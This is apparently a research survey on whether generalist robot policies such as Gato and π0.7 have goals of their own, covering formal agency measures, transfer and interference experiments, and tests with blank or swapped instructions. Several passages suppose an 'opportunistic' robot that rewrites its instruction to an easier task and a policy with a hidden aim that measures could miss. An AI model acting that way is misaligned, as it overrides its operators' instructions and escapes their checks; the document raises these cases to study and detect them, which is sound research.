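The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the proposal into a calculation. They compared two kinds of description of a system's behaviour. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. Both kinds start with probability one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

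P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged by their prior weights, assign to the observed actions, and M_device is the same for device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on an object moving through a small grid with walls and four balloons. A device could react only to the square ahead and its own last move, while an agent had one of the balloons as its goal. The test classified an object that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device. It classified one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of more than 900 to 1. Even an object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach.

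An agent in this sense need not plan. The policy network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo can choose a strong move without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. Similarly, within an episode, "it is trying to get the bowl onto the plate" is a much shorter description of a vision-language-action model than a list of its several billion parameters.

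The method is less decisive across episodes. In one trial, the object headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. With a single fixed goal, the agent descriptions predicted this worse than the device descriptions. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent descriptions predicted it much better. They set the probability of a change at step t to 1/(t + 1), so with ten possible goals, a switch to a particular one at step 1,000 makes the behaviour about 10,000 times less probable.

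An observer who watches a household robot move from dishes to laundry incurs that penalty only if the prompt is hidden. Someone who can read the prompt can predict every switch with the description "it follows the prompt". But a robot that changes goals with each prompt and a robot with one lifelong goal both count as agents here. To tell them apart, we need to compare an agent description with a fixed goal to one whose goal depends on the prompt.

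MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score that allows this comparison, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. The assumed pursuer may be imperfect. For a single decision d in situation s, it chooses with probability

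π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

where a larger β means that it picks the better action more reliably. With k available actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k) ]

where the average is over the system's actual behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

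If the utility function is unknown, the investigator chooses some target variables and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. When the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including that of the twitching creature. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing targets other than actions, such as states of the environment. They also note that the targets must include the instruction if we want to fully measure how goal-directed a goal-conditioned agent is.

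We can apply this to a robot that is told to put a bowl on the plate or on the stove, each equally often. Three possible robots score as follows.

| Robot | Target: final position only | Targets: final position and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the instruction | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always uses the plate | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always obeys "plate", but obeys "stove" only 60% of the time | 0.08 | 0.36 |

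The fully obedient robot scores zero until we include the instruction, because no fixed preference for the plate or the stove helps predict what it will do. The robot that always uses the plate gets the same score with or without the instruction. The partly obedient robot leans slightly towards the plate, which shows up even when we leave the instruction out. Comparing the two columns therefore gives a rough measure of how much of the apparent goal comes from the prompt.

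The score still does not distinguish a goal from a habit that produces the same result. It can also miss a goal if nobody measures the relevant variable. For example, a robot that aims to keep the cat out of the kitchen may score low if the investigator records only the dishes. The score is also hard to compute, and MacDermott and colleagues, who tested it on a grid of 40 squares, warned that it may be intractable in larger settings. It also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is straightforward in a simulator such as LIBERO but difficult in a home.

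### Whether behaviour adapts to its consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper argues that what a system actually does is not enough to identify it as an agent, and gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

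The example is again a mouse, this time on ice. The mouse chooses left or right but sometimes slips the other way, and the cheese is usually on the right. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse starts going left. If the ice begins to send it the wrong way most of the time, it reverses its choice. A further test shows that the cheese matters to the mouse for its own sake, while its position matters only as a means of getting the cheese. When its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice.

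Trained policies generally fail this test. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat, which would keep turning on the heater even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room. A designer who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does pass. They likewise count the reinforcement-learning process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

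Gato fails the test even if we count its training process as part of the system. If someone reversed the controls of an Atari game and retrained Gato on the old recordings, it would learn the old button presses again. It would adapt only if the specialists first learned the new controls and were recorded again. The smallest system that passes the test therefore includes the specialists, or, for robots trained on human demonstrations, the people who gave them. Much of the goal-directedness we see in an imitation-trained policy lies outside the network.

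A policy with fixed weights may still adapt within an episode if it remembers enough of what has just happened. Suppose a robot's motor commands suddenly have the opposite effect, and the policy reverses them after a second or two of moving the wrong way. On a generous reading, that policy meets the definition of agency. Reaching again for a dropped bowl is weaker evidence, because a fixed rule for reaching towards visible bowls would produce the same behaviour.

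Kenton and colleagues also count agents by assigning decisions to the same agent if they respond to the same utility variable. Of all the formal accounts, this rule comes closest to testing whether tasks share a goal. Suppose a cat learns to open the kitchen door, and a robot changes its decisions to keep the cat out both while doing dishes and while doing laundry. The rule would then assign those decisions to one agent. If the dish decisions respond only to the state of the dishes and the laundry decisions only to the state of the clothes, there are two agents, even if both use the same weights.

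The rule counts a person and a robot who share a utility function as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues themselves call incorrect. The count also depends on how finely we describe the system. In actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning design, one component predicts the reward for each action and another uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed diagram of this system and one in a coarser diagram, and regard both diagrams as accurate. The robot running π0.7, with one network writing subtasks and another moving the arms, might likewise count as one agent or more than one.

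### What a competent policy must know about its world

These definitions barely address shared machinery, but a theorem about goal-conditioned policies comes closer. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy that is good enough at many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They count Gato among the "model-free" generalists, which were not explicitly trained to predict their surroundings. Their theorem challenges the hope that such systems can become fully general without learning a model.

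*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. The network that generates subgoal images for π0.7 would qualify under some of these uses. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state.

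The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The policy observes the full state and chooses actions without randomness.
- Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
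- For every such goal, the policy succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible policy would achieve. The number δ is therefore a maximum failure rate relative to that policy.

If these hold and n is greater than 1, anyone who can query the policy can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the policy choices between two incompatible goals. To estimate how often a push moves a certain block, for example, we could let the policy choose between making the push work more than six times in ten and making it work at most six times. A competent policy pursues the likelier option, so its first move is evidence about the probability. Repeating this with different thresholds narrows the estimate.

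The guarantee is weak for short tasks. For an event with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.37 for goals with five stages. The bound falls to about 0.11 with 51 stages and to 0.01 with about 5,000. Richens and colleagues also proved that a policy that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action need not contain such a model. However, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered accurate models from policies that failed completely at some goals, as long as the policies performed well on average on long goals.

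Gato and the VLAs do not meet the assumptions as stated. A robot in a kitchen sees only part of it, the kitchen does not have a small finite set of states, and nobody has shown that these policies are competent at all combinations of subgoals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments and stochastic policies. It also proves the result for less general agents, whose goals involve choosing between just two subgoals. These extensions weaken the assumptions, but they still require the agent to be competent.

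Even where the theorem applies, it establishes shared machinery only in a limited sense. The policy as a whole must contain information about one environment, and the policy's behaviour under many goals reveals that information. But the proof relies only on this behaviour, so a large collection of separate programs, one for each goal, would also meet the theorem's conditions if each were competent. Storing the physics of pushing once, for use in every task, would take less space, but the theorem does not require it.

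The theorem does not support the idea of a shared goal, because the person testing the policy supplies the goals. The fixated robot would fail the competence condition because it never folds a shirt, and so would the opportunistic robot whenever it swapped a hard instruction for an easy one. A competent policy could still have an aim of its own, as long as pursuing it reduced the policy's success only slightly. With δ at 0.1, the policy could lose up to a tenth of its achievable success this way and still meet the condition.

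Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and an optimal policy. Their own method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. Finding a hidden goal would therefore call for inverse reinforcement learning, but this can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several different environments, which even a high LIBERO score does not establish.

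### Agents that the prompt brings about

The accounts so far mostly ask whether the policy is an agent. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that this is the wrong question for models like GPT. It compares a model trained to predict text to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things that obey those laws. A character may have goals, as an animal does, even though the laws that govern it have none. The essay calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra.

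On this view, the network can produce agents when someone prompts it to, but is itself neither an agent nor a tool for a fixed task. The agents it produces may be temporary, incompetent or opposed to one another. According to the essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective and any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own power.

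Janus also explains why such a model should not behave like the opportunistic robot. During training, the network predicts the next token of an existing text, and its predictions never influence which text comes next, so it gets no direct reward for making future prompts easier. Janus contrasts this with Gwern Branwen's remark that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. If GPT wanted to predict well, we might expect it to steer conversations towards predictable text and resist being switched off, but janus saw no reason in its training for it to do either.

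Much of this carries over to robot policies trained by imitation. Gato learned from fixed recordings, so its actions never affected its training data, and the specialists it copied had no common reward. π0.7 is an even clearer case, because it is also trained to predict the actions in poorly performed tasks.

GPT generates both a character and its surroundings, but Gato's training loss covered only text and actions, so a game or a real room has to supply the surroundings. A robot policy also has a much smaller range of characters, because nearly all of its demonstrators were carrying out assigned tasks. An agent that carries out an assigned task and then disappears is very close to a service in Drexler's later sense of a role that a prompt assigns.

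Janus objects to describing GPT as behaviour cloning with the prompt as a selector, because GPT can respond sensibly to combinations that never occurred in its training data. Gato showed little of this ability, so the selector description fits it fairly well. Newer policies may combine instructions more freely, in which case the simulator view would fit them better.

The essay leaves open what happens when a reward-maximising agent generated all the training examples. A perfect imitation of one such agent would act just like it in the situations the recordings cover. Gato imitates many specialists, which makes a common aim less likely but doesn't rule out a tendency they all shared. The simulator view also applies only to a network that has learned to predict without acquiring some other objective along the way, a condition Janus states. The essay can therefore show only that prediction gives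 a network little reason to develop goals of its own, not that the network lacks them. The argument would also be weaker if developers then trained a policy by rewarding the results of its own actions.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

In ordinary use, someone gives a clear instruction and the robot carries it out. Nearly every account predicts this, so distinguishing between the accounts requires testing the robot in less ordinary situations.

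Experimenters could build the worked example by giving a policy a visible, working way to change its instruction and then varying how much effort the change takes. An opportunistic policy would change the instruction when doing so was easy and the assigned task was hard, and would stop as the effort rose. An imitator would use the option about as often as its demonstrators did in similar scenes, however much effort it took. The policy would need some experience with the option first, since otherwise it might leave the instruction alone only because it didn't know what the option did.

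Experimenters could distinguish an obedient policy from a simulator by making the prompt conflict with the recent past. Suppose the instruction is "plate", but the episode starts with several seconds of recorded movement towards the stove. An obedient policy takes its goal from the prompt, so it should turn back to the plate. A simulator uses both the instruction and the movement to infer what kind of episode this is, so it might carry on to the stove if the movement is the stronger clue. Gato's self-delusion is an example of this failure without a conflicting prompt.

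The quality field in π0.7's prompt allows another test, which checks whether the weights contain a general drive to succeed. If they do, asking for quality 1 should produce better work than the poor demonstrations with that label, especially on easy tasks. A simulator, or a service asked for poor work, should do about as poorly as those demonstrations, so the test can't distinguish between these two.

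To find a shared goal, experimenters would need to look for a result that stays the same across many prompts. The MEG score on outcomes alone could flag candidates, but a result might also stay the same because the robot ignores its instructions, as some do because the scene usually indicates the task. Experimenters would therefore also have to change the circumstances, as with the jammed kitchen door, and check whether the behaviour stops when it no longer serves the supposed goal. In a home with no cat, a robot that aims to keep the cat out should leave the door open, whether it was told to do the dishes or the laundry, while a robot that copies a habit would probably still shut it.

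## Training experiments on transfer and interference between tasks

Researchers have tested whether tasks share machinery far more than whether they share a goal. They usually train a policy on several tasks and check whether it performs each one better or worse than a policy trained on that task alone. If practice with drawers makes a robot better at opening ovens, the two tasks probably use some of the same weights.

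For a task g, transfer is the difference

T(g) = S_joint(g) − S_alone(g)

where S_joint(g) is the success rate on g after training on g together with other tasks, and S_alone(g) is the success rate after training on g only. Both policies must learn from the same demonstrations of g. Suppose a robot opens an oven in 45% of episodes after training on 50 oven demonstrations, and in 60% when the training also includes drawers. The transfer is then 15 percentage points. A negative value means that the tasks interfere.

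Without the condition about equal data, a policy trained on a thousand tasks might do better only because it had seen more ovens. Ideally the two policies would also have the same design and starting weights, and each would train until it stopped improving.

Few robotics papers report this exact comparison. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closest in *HUMANO*, a benchmark for humanoid robots. They trained one model on ten tasks at once and then on each task separately, with the same demonstrations. Most other studies train a policy on many tasks, then fine-tune it on a new one and compare it with a policy that skipped the first stage. This keeps the data for the new task equal, but the policy learns the tasks in sequence instead of together. Some of the most impressive demonstrations have no separately trained policy to compare with.

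### Gato's mixed results

Gato's experiments date from 2022 and are now mostly history, but they already included both transfer and interference.

The clearest case of transfer was block stacking. In all of Gato's stacking data, the robot put a red block on a blue one. In less than three hours, Reed and colleagues then recorded 500 demonstrations of a new task, putting the blue block on a green one. After fine-tuning on these, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. A policy trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It reliably moved to the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never completed a stable stack.

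Reed and colleagues added some simulated demonstrations of the new task to Gato's fine-tuning data, and the other policy may not have had them, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points. Still, the experiment doesn't show that training on Atari or image captions helped with stacking, since the red-on-blue episodes alone might account for the whole gain.

Another experiment addressed that problem by varying the pretraining data. Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks when pretraining a smaller, 364-million-parameter version of Gato, then fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared models pretrained on all the remaining data, only on other tasks from the same domain, only on text and images, and not pretrained at all.

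For two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job, pretraining on everything worked best and pretraining on the same domain came second. Pretraining on only text and images gave no benefit for the pole and was worse than no pretraining for the assembly job. Neither task uses camera images, so having learned to process pictures and sentences was little help. Pretraining on text and images did help in a third task, collecting apples in a simulated maze. Reed and colleagues suggested this was because the maze looks fairly natural.

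On the fourth task, the Atari game Boxing, the network that started from random weights seemed to do better than every pretrained one, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspected that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data for pretraining to help.

"A Generalist Agent" also describes a network of Gato's full size trained only on 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. The specialists that supplied the data had scored below the average human on the other seven games, so the Atari-only network did as well on this measure as its data allowed. The result suggests that learning hundreds of other tasks made Gato somewhat worse at Atari. However, Gato also had much less practice at the 51 games, which supplied only 9.5% of its training examples. The Atari-only network was also a generalist of a kind, since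 it learned all 51 games together.

On the original stacking task, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 50.2% of attempts, about the same as the 49% achieved by an earlier policy of a different design that was trained only to stack.

### Evidence for transfer

Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale in simulated kitchens. They pretrained GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's VLA, on 300 kitchen tasks with 100 human demonstrations of each, then fine-tuned it on 50 target tasks in different kitchens. With 50 demonstrations per target task, the model succeeded in 40.0% of episodes, compared with 21.0% without the kitchen pretraining. With 500 demonstrations, the figures were 52.5% and 43.7%.

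Some of this gain came from extra practice, because 34 of the 50 target tasks were also among the 300. The other 16 were new, and each required several steps. On these, pretraining raised success from 11.2% to 32.3% with 50 demonstrations, and from 33.3% to 44.0% with 500. A pretrained policy with 50 demonstrations of a new task did almost as well as one with 500 and no pretraining. This is strong evidence that policies use shared machinery for different kitchen tasks. It does not quite fit the definition of transfer, because even the policies without pretraining learned their target tasks in groups of 16 or 18 rather than one at a time.

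In a second study, the extra data came from humans. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded people doing household tasks with cameras worn on their heads and wrists. They reconstructed the hand movements in 3D and trained π0.5 to predict them, just as it predicts the movements of a robot's grippers. They described human and robot movements in a similar way but made no other special effort to match the two kinds of data.

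In each of four tests, the human recordings contained something the robot data lacked. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human recordings showed people sorting the eggs by colour. A policy fine-tuned on robot data alone placed the eggs more or less at random and got 57% right. Adding five hours of human recordings raised that to 78%. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new kinds of objects on it rose from 53% to 63%.

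The human recordings showed the target task itself, so these gains measure transfer between bodies more than transfer between tasks. But Kareer and colleagues also varied the policy's earlier training, and training on other tasks mattered a great deal. They repeated the fine-tuning from a vision-language model with no robot training and from models trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task. Adding human recordings gave no benefit to the model with no robot training or the one trained on 25%. On the dresser task it gave no benefit at 50% either, and may have done harm. Clear gains appeared from 75% on, and grew further when the pretraining also included other kinds of robot.

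The egg test shows this most clearly. More varied pretraining made the policy better at learning to sort eggs from human recordings. Without those recordings, its score stayed flat, since no robot had ever done the task. Kareer and colleagues also plotted the network's activations for human and robot data. The two formed separate clusters after little pretraining and increasingly overlapped as the pretraining became more varied. Such plots can distort distances, but the pattern fits the idea that the policy had come to process hands and grippers similarly.

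π0.7 went further in April 2026, with tasks for which the robot had no data at all. Ai and colleagues had collected most of their laundry data on a small robot with two light arms. They then asked π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with a pair of much longer and heavier industrial arms, which had never folded laundry in training. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% when they steered the same robot by remote control. The operators did slightly better on partial progress, with 90.9% of the task complete on average compared with 85.6%.

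π0.7 did not just replay the movements from the small robot. People who operated that robot usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. To do this, it had to combine what it knew about shirts from one robot with what it knew about moving the other.

π0.7 also combined skills in new ways. With no robot data for these tasks, it could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan. It could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer from a single command, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. A planner trained on those instructions could later replace the person. The tasks were not entirely new, because similar appliances appeared in π0.7's videos of people and in outside datasets.

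In all these cases, a policy trained separately on the same data would have had nothing to learn from. If we count its score as zero, the transfer on the shirt is the whole 80 points. That is reasonable, but the figure depends on an assumed baseline and doesn't show which of the many other tasks helped.

Ai and colleagues' comparison of π0.7 with specialists was less clean, because the specialists had been fine-tuned from an earlier generalist, π0.6, and π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of specialists at work. π0.7 matched these specialists, each fine-tuned for a single job such as making espresso, and was faster than they were at folding varied laundry and building boxes.

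### Evidence for interference

Fu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned one copy of GR00T N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's model, on ten basic humanoid tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. They also fine-tuned a separate copy for each task on the same 50 demonstrations. The single-task models succeeded in 40.4% of episodes on average, and the joint model in 21.6%.

| Task | Trained alone (%) | Trained jointly (%) | Transfer (points) |
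|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a ball | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Press a button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up a basket | 56 | 48 | −8 |
| Sit on a chair | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| Pick up a bottle | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Pick up a box | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Push a dolly | 96 | 68 | −28 |
| Pick up an apple | 56 | 16 | −40 |
| Push a chair | 56 | 12 | −44 |
| Pick up a plate | 64 | 12 | −52 |
| Average | 40.4 | 21.6 | −18.8 |

Each task's figure comes from 25 episodes, so the difference for the basket is only two episodes. The average gap is much too large to be due to luck in the test episodes, though luck in training could have contributed. Surprisingly, similar tasks did not help one another more. Picking up an apple and picking up a plate from a table seem to need much the same movements, yet both were among the tasks that lost most. The only task to gain was kicking a ball, which has little in common with the others.

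Even with equal data, the joint and single-task models may have had unequal amounts of training on each task. The joint model trained for 20,000 steps, divided among ten tasks. If each single-task model also trained for 20,000 steps, it trained on its own task about ten times as much as the joint model did. The single-task models were also less specialised than their name suggests, since they too started from NVIDIA's pretrained weights. The experiment therefore measures the effect of training a model that already has broad training on ten more tasks together.

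Another result from HUMANO makes it hard to conclude that joint training is harmful in general. Fu and colleagues pretrained the same model on all 100 of the benchmark's tasks, then briefly trained it on the ten basic ones together. It succeeded in 54.4% of episodes, more than either the joint model or the single-task models. The comparison is uneven because this version had about 80,000 training steps in total. But if many tasks inevitably interfered with one another, adding 90 more should have lowered the success rate.

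Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, studied the effects of more varied pretraining data. They started with parts of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many robots, then added recordings from other real robots, simulated robots, and finally robots whose data gave joint angles instead of hand position. After each pretraining run, they fine-tuned the model on all four LIBERO suites together, with only five demonstrations per task, once with the vision-language part frozen and once with all weights trainable. They also tested the models on RoboCasa, the smaller predecessor of RoboCasa365.

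| Pretraining data | LIBERO, frozen (%) | LIBERO, trainable (%) | RoboCasa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot data | 66.9 | 81.9 | 45.1 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 77.3 | 86.4 | 54.7 |
| Plus other real robots | 73.8 | 84.0 | 48.8 |
| Plus simulated robots | 72.1 | 83.7 | 49.6 |
| Plus joint-angle data | 75.1 | 84.5 | 50.0 |

With the vision-language part frozen, the first two additions lowered LIBERO success from 77.3% to 73.8% and then to 72.1%, and the last recovered some of the loss. Wang and colleagues concluded that simply pooling very different robot datasets causes destructive interference. That conclusion applies only to the additions, because every pretrained model still outperformed the one with no robot pretraining. The first dataset already contained several kinds of robot, so some mixing of robot bodies evidently did more good than harm.

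The gain from pretraining was also very uneven across suites. When all the weights were trainable, pretraining on Open X-Embodiment raised success on LIBERO-Goal from 76.4% to 92.8%, but changed success on the other three suites by less than four points in either direction. LIBERO-Goal depends most on the instruction, so pretraining on other robots' data may have helped mainly by teaching the policy how instructions relate to movements, and much less by teaching it to grasp.

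### What could produce both patterns

Joint training adjusts the same weights to reduce the losses of several tasks at once. Suppose L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two tasks. Each has a gradient, written ∇L, which is the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest. Training on the second task moves the weights a small distance η against its gradient, and this changes the loss on the first task by approximately

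ΔL₁ ≈ −η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and practising the second task also improves performance on the first. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and performance on the first task gets worse. Picking up a cup and picking up a bottle both require the gripper to close at the right moment, so their gradients may largely agree. Opening and closing a drawer require opposite movements in scenes that look alike, so their gradients may conflict until the network has learned to use the instruction to tell the two tasks apart.

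When two tasks depend on separate weights, the dot product of their gradients is zero, and training on one does not affect the other. Interference from conflicting gradients is therefore evidence that tasks share weights, just as transfer is. However, none of these studies measured gradients, so gradient conflict is a plausible but unproven explanation of their results.

An experiment with π0.7 comes closest to testing the idea. Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. When the prompt included labels for quality and speed, the models kept improving as the data grew, even though the added recordings were worse on average. Without the labels, more data could make the model worse, because the prompt didn't let the network tell good folding from bad. This conflict was between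 ways of doing one task, but different tasks could conflict for the same reason if the network doesn't separate them well.

Limited capacity could also cause interference, because a small network may lose precision on one task in order to represent another. Reed and colleagues trained three sizes of Gato, found that scores improved with size, and suggested that a larger Gato might close the gap in Atari. But the number of tasks alone does not determine how much capacity a network needs. They also trained a network of just 79 million parameters on 50 simulated manipulation tasks, and it succeeded in 96.6% of episodes on average. Those tasks used the same simulated arm and had much in common, while Gato also had to play Atari and write captions.

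The number of trainable weights may also matter. In the humanoid experiments, the vision and language parts of GR00T stayed frozen, so all ten tasks had to be learned by changing the remaining parts. In the study by Wang and colleagues, adding other real and simulated robots to the training lowered LIBERO scores by 5.2 points with the vision-language part frozen and by 2.7 points with it trainable. This difference is consistent with limited capacity, although higher scores also have less room to vary.

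Too little training can be mistaken for too little capacity. Wang and colleagues' standard pretraining ran for 240,000 steps of 256 examples, or about 61 million examples. Their full mixture contained about 180 million, so the model saw at most about a third of it. If they trained on the smaller mixtures for the same number of steps, each added dataset meant less training on the earlier ones. Performance could then fall even if the tasks did not interact, so a negative T(g) is weaker evidence of shared machinery than a positive one.

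Differences between robot bodies can also cause interference, because the same command can mean different things on different robots. Suppose two robots on opposite sides of a table reach for the same cup. One moves north and the other south if the data uses fixed directions in the room, but both move forward if it uses directions relative to the hand. Wang and colleagues compared these two kinds of description, testing two versions of each. On LIBERO with all weights trainable, pretraining lowered success by 0.5 to 0.9 points with room directions and raised it by 2.4 to 2.6 points with hand directions. These differences are small, and the better version of each did about equally well on a real robot, but they suggest that some interference comes from how people record the data and has little to do with the tasks themselves.

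Diversity can help because it makes separate solutions harder to learn. With a few scenes and tasks, a network can handle human hands and robot grippers in different ways and still fit its training data. As the number of combinations grows, it becomes easier to learn one way of reaching for a cup that works for both. The threshold that Kareer and colleagues found fits this account, and so does another experiment with π0.7. Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks from one model's training set and a random 20% from another's. The model without the most varied tasks did much worse on new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

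The two groups varied different things, which may explain why more varied data lowered success on LIBERO but not here. Up to the 100% level, Kareer and colleagues added new scenes and tasks on the same kinds of robot that they later tested. Wang and colleagues added other bodies, simulated images and another format for the movements. Variety in bodies cannot be the whole explanation, because Kareer and colleagues also saw a benefit when they then added other robots. Data quality may matter too. In *RoboCasa365*, adding 1,615 hours of computer-generated demonstrations to the pretraining data lowered success on the 16 new tasks from 32.3% to 22.7% when the policy had 50 demonstrations of each task. Nasiriany and colleagues noted that the generated demonstrations varied in quality.

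### Why transfer does not imply a shared goal

There is strong evidence that current policies share machinery across tasks and robots. π0.7 could fold a shirt with unfamiliar arms, which is hard to explain if each task and each robot had its own separate circuits. This is evidence against the view that a generalist policy is a collection of unrelated programs in one file, but it is compatible with Drexler's idea of a service, which places no restriction on how a provider does its work.

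Any provider whose services draw on common training would show positive transfer. A carpenter who has learned to saw straight while building shelves will also make better tables, but the customer still decides which of the two the carpenter builds.

Gato's stacking experiment separates skill from goal especially well. Before fine-tuning, every stacking episode Gato had learned from ended with the red block on the blue one. Its ability to stack still carried over when fine-tuning changed the target to blue on green. If the ability had been inseparable from the original result, the earlier training should have made the new task harder to learn. The experiment cannot rule out a goal of some other kind, since fine-tuning changes the weights and could replace one goal with another.

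The transfer measure would also miss a persistent goal, such as keeping the cat out of the kitchen, if pursuing it did not reduce success at the assigned tasks.

A policy can carry behaviours as well as skills from one task to another, and shared machinery is easiest to mistake for a shared goal when it does. Reed and colleagues warned that a generalist might transfer a behaviour, such as fighting in arcade games, to the wrong context. A robot that shoved objects because it had learned to fight in games might seem aggressive across many tasks even if the shoving served no goal.

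Interference also does not show that a policy is a bundle of separate agents. The wrist movements a tennis player learns for badminton may spoil their forehand, but the player is still one agent who wants to win at both sports.

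## Experiments that remove or change the prompt

If a generalist policy is a set of services, it should do what its prompt specifies and otherwise do nothing. Gato and π0.7 run only on demand, but a stricter test of this view is to keep the software and cameras running and withhold the task. Researchers have run this test on many vision-language-action models, and most went ahead with a task anyway.

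### What a service, an agent and a habit would each do

Experimenters have used three manipulations: blanking out the instruction or replacing it with nonsense, swapping it for another task that is possible in the same scene, and keeping the instruction but changing the scene. A clean service, an agent with its own goal and a habit should respond differently. A habit here is a sequence of movements that a familiar scene sets off, whether or not the movements still achieve anything.

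| Manipulation | Clean service | Agent with its own goal | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or meaningless instruction | Holds still | Pursues its goal | Makes the usual movements |
| Swapped instruction | Does the new task | Keeps to its goal if the two conflict | Makes the usual movements |
| Target object moved | Reaches for the new place | Reaches for the new place if it needs the object | Reaches for the old place |
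| Target object removed | Stops | Searches, or tries another way | Grasps where the object used to be |

We can test whether a policy is acting as an agent or from habit by changing the scene, as in the example of the jammed kitchen door. Removing the instruction doesn't distinguish the two, because the policy would start moving in either case.

We should expect movement in any case because imitation training pairs every input with a demonstrated movement, as Jang, Choi and colleagues point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026). Each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also cut out the moments when the robot stood still, so a policy trained on such data has no examples of waiting.

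### Blank and meaningless instructions

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording the instructions did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open VLA, so they tested it with blank instructions on all four LIBERO suites. Success on LIBERO-Object was largely unchanged. They reported a marked fall only on the long tasks, which they thought depended more on the instruction.

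Later measurements match the earlier ones on LIBERO-Object but show the large drop on a different task suite. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies with and without the instruction.

| Policy | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
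| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5, without | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0, with instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0, without | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

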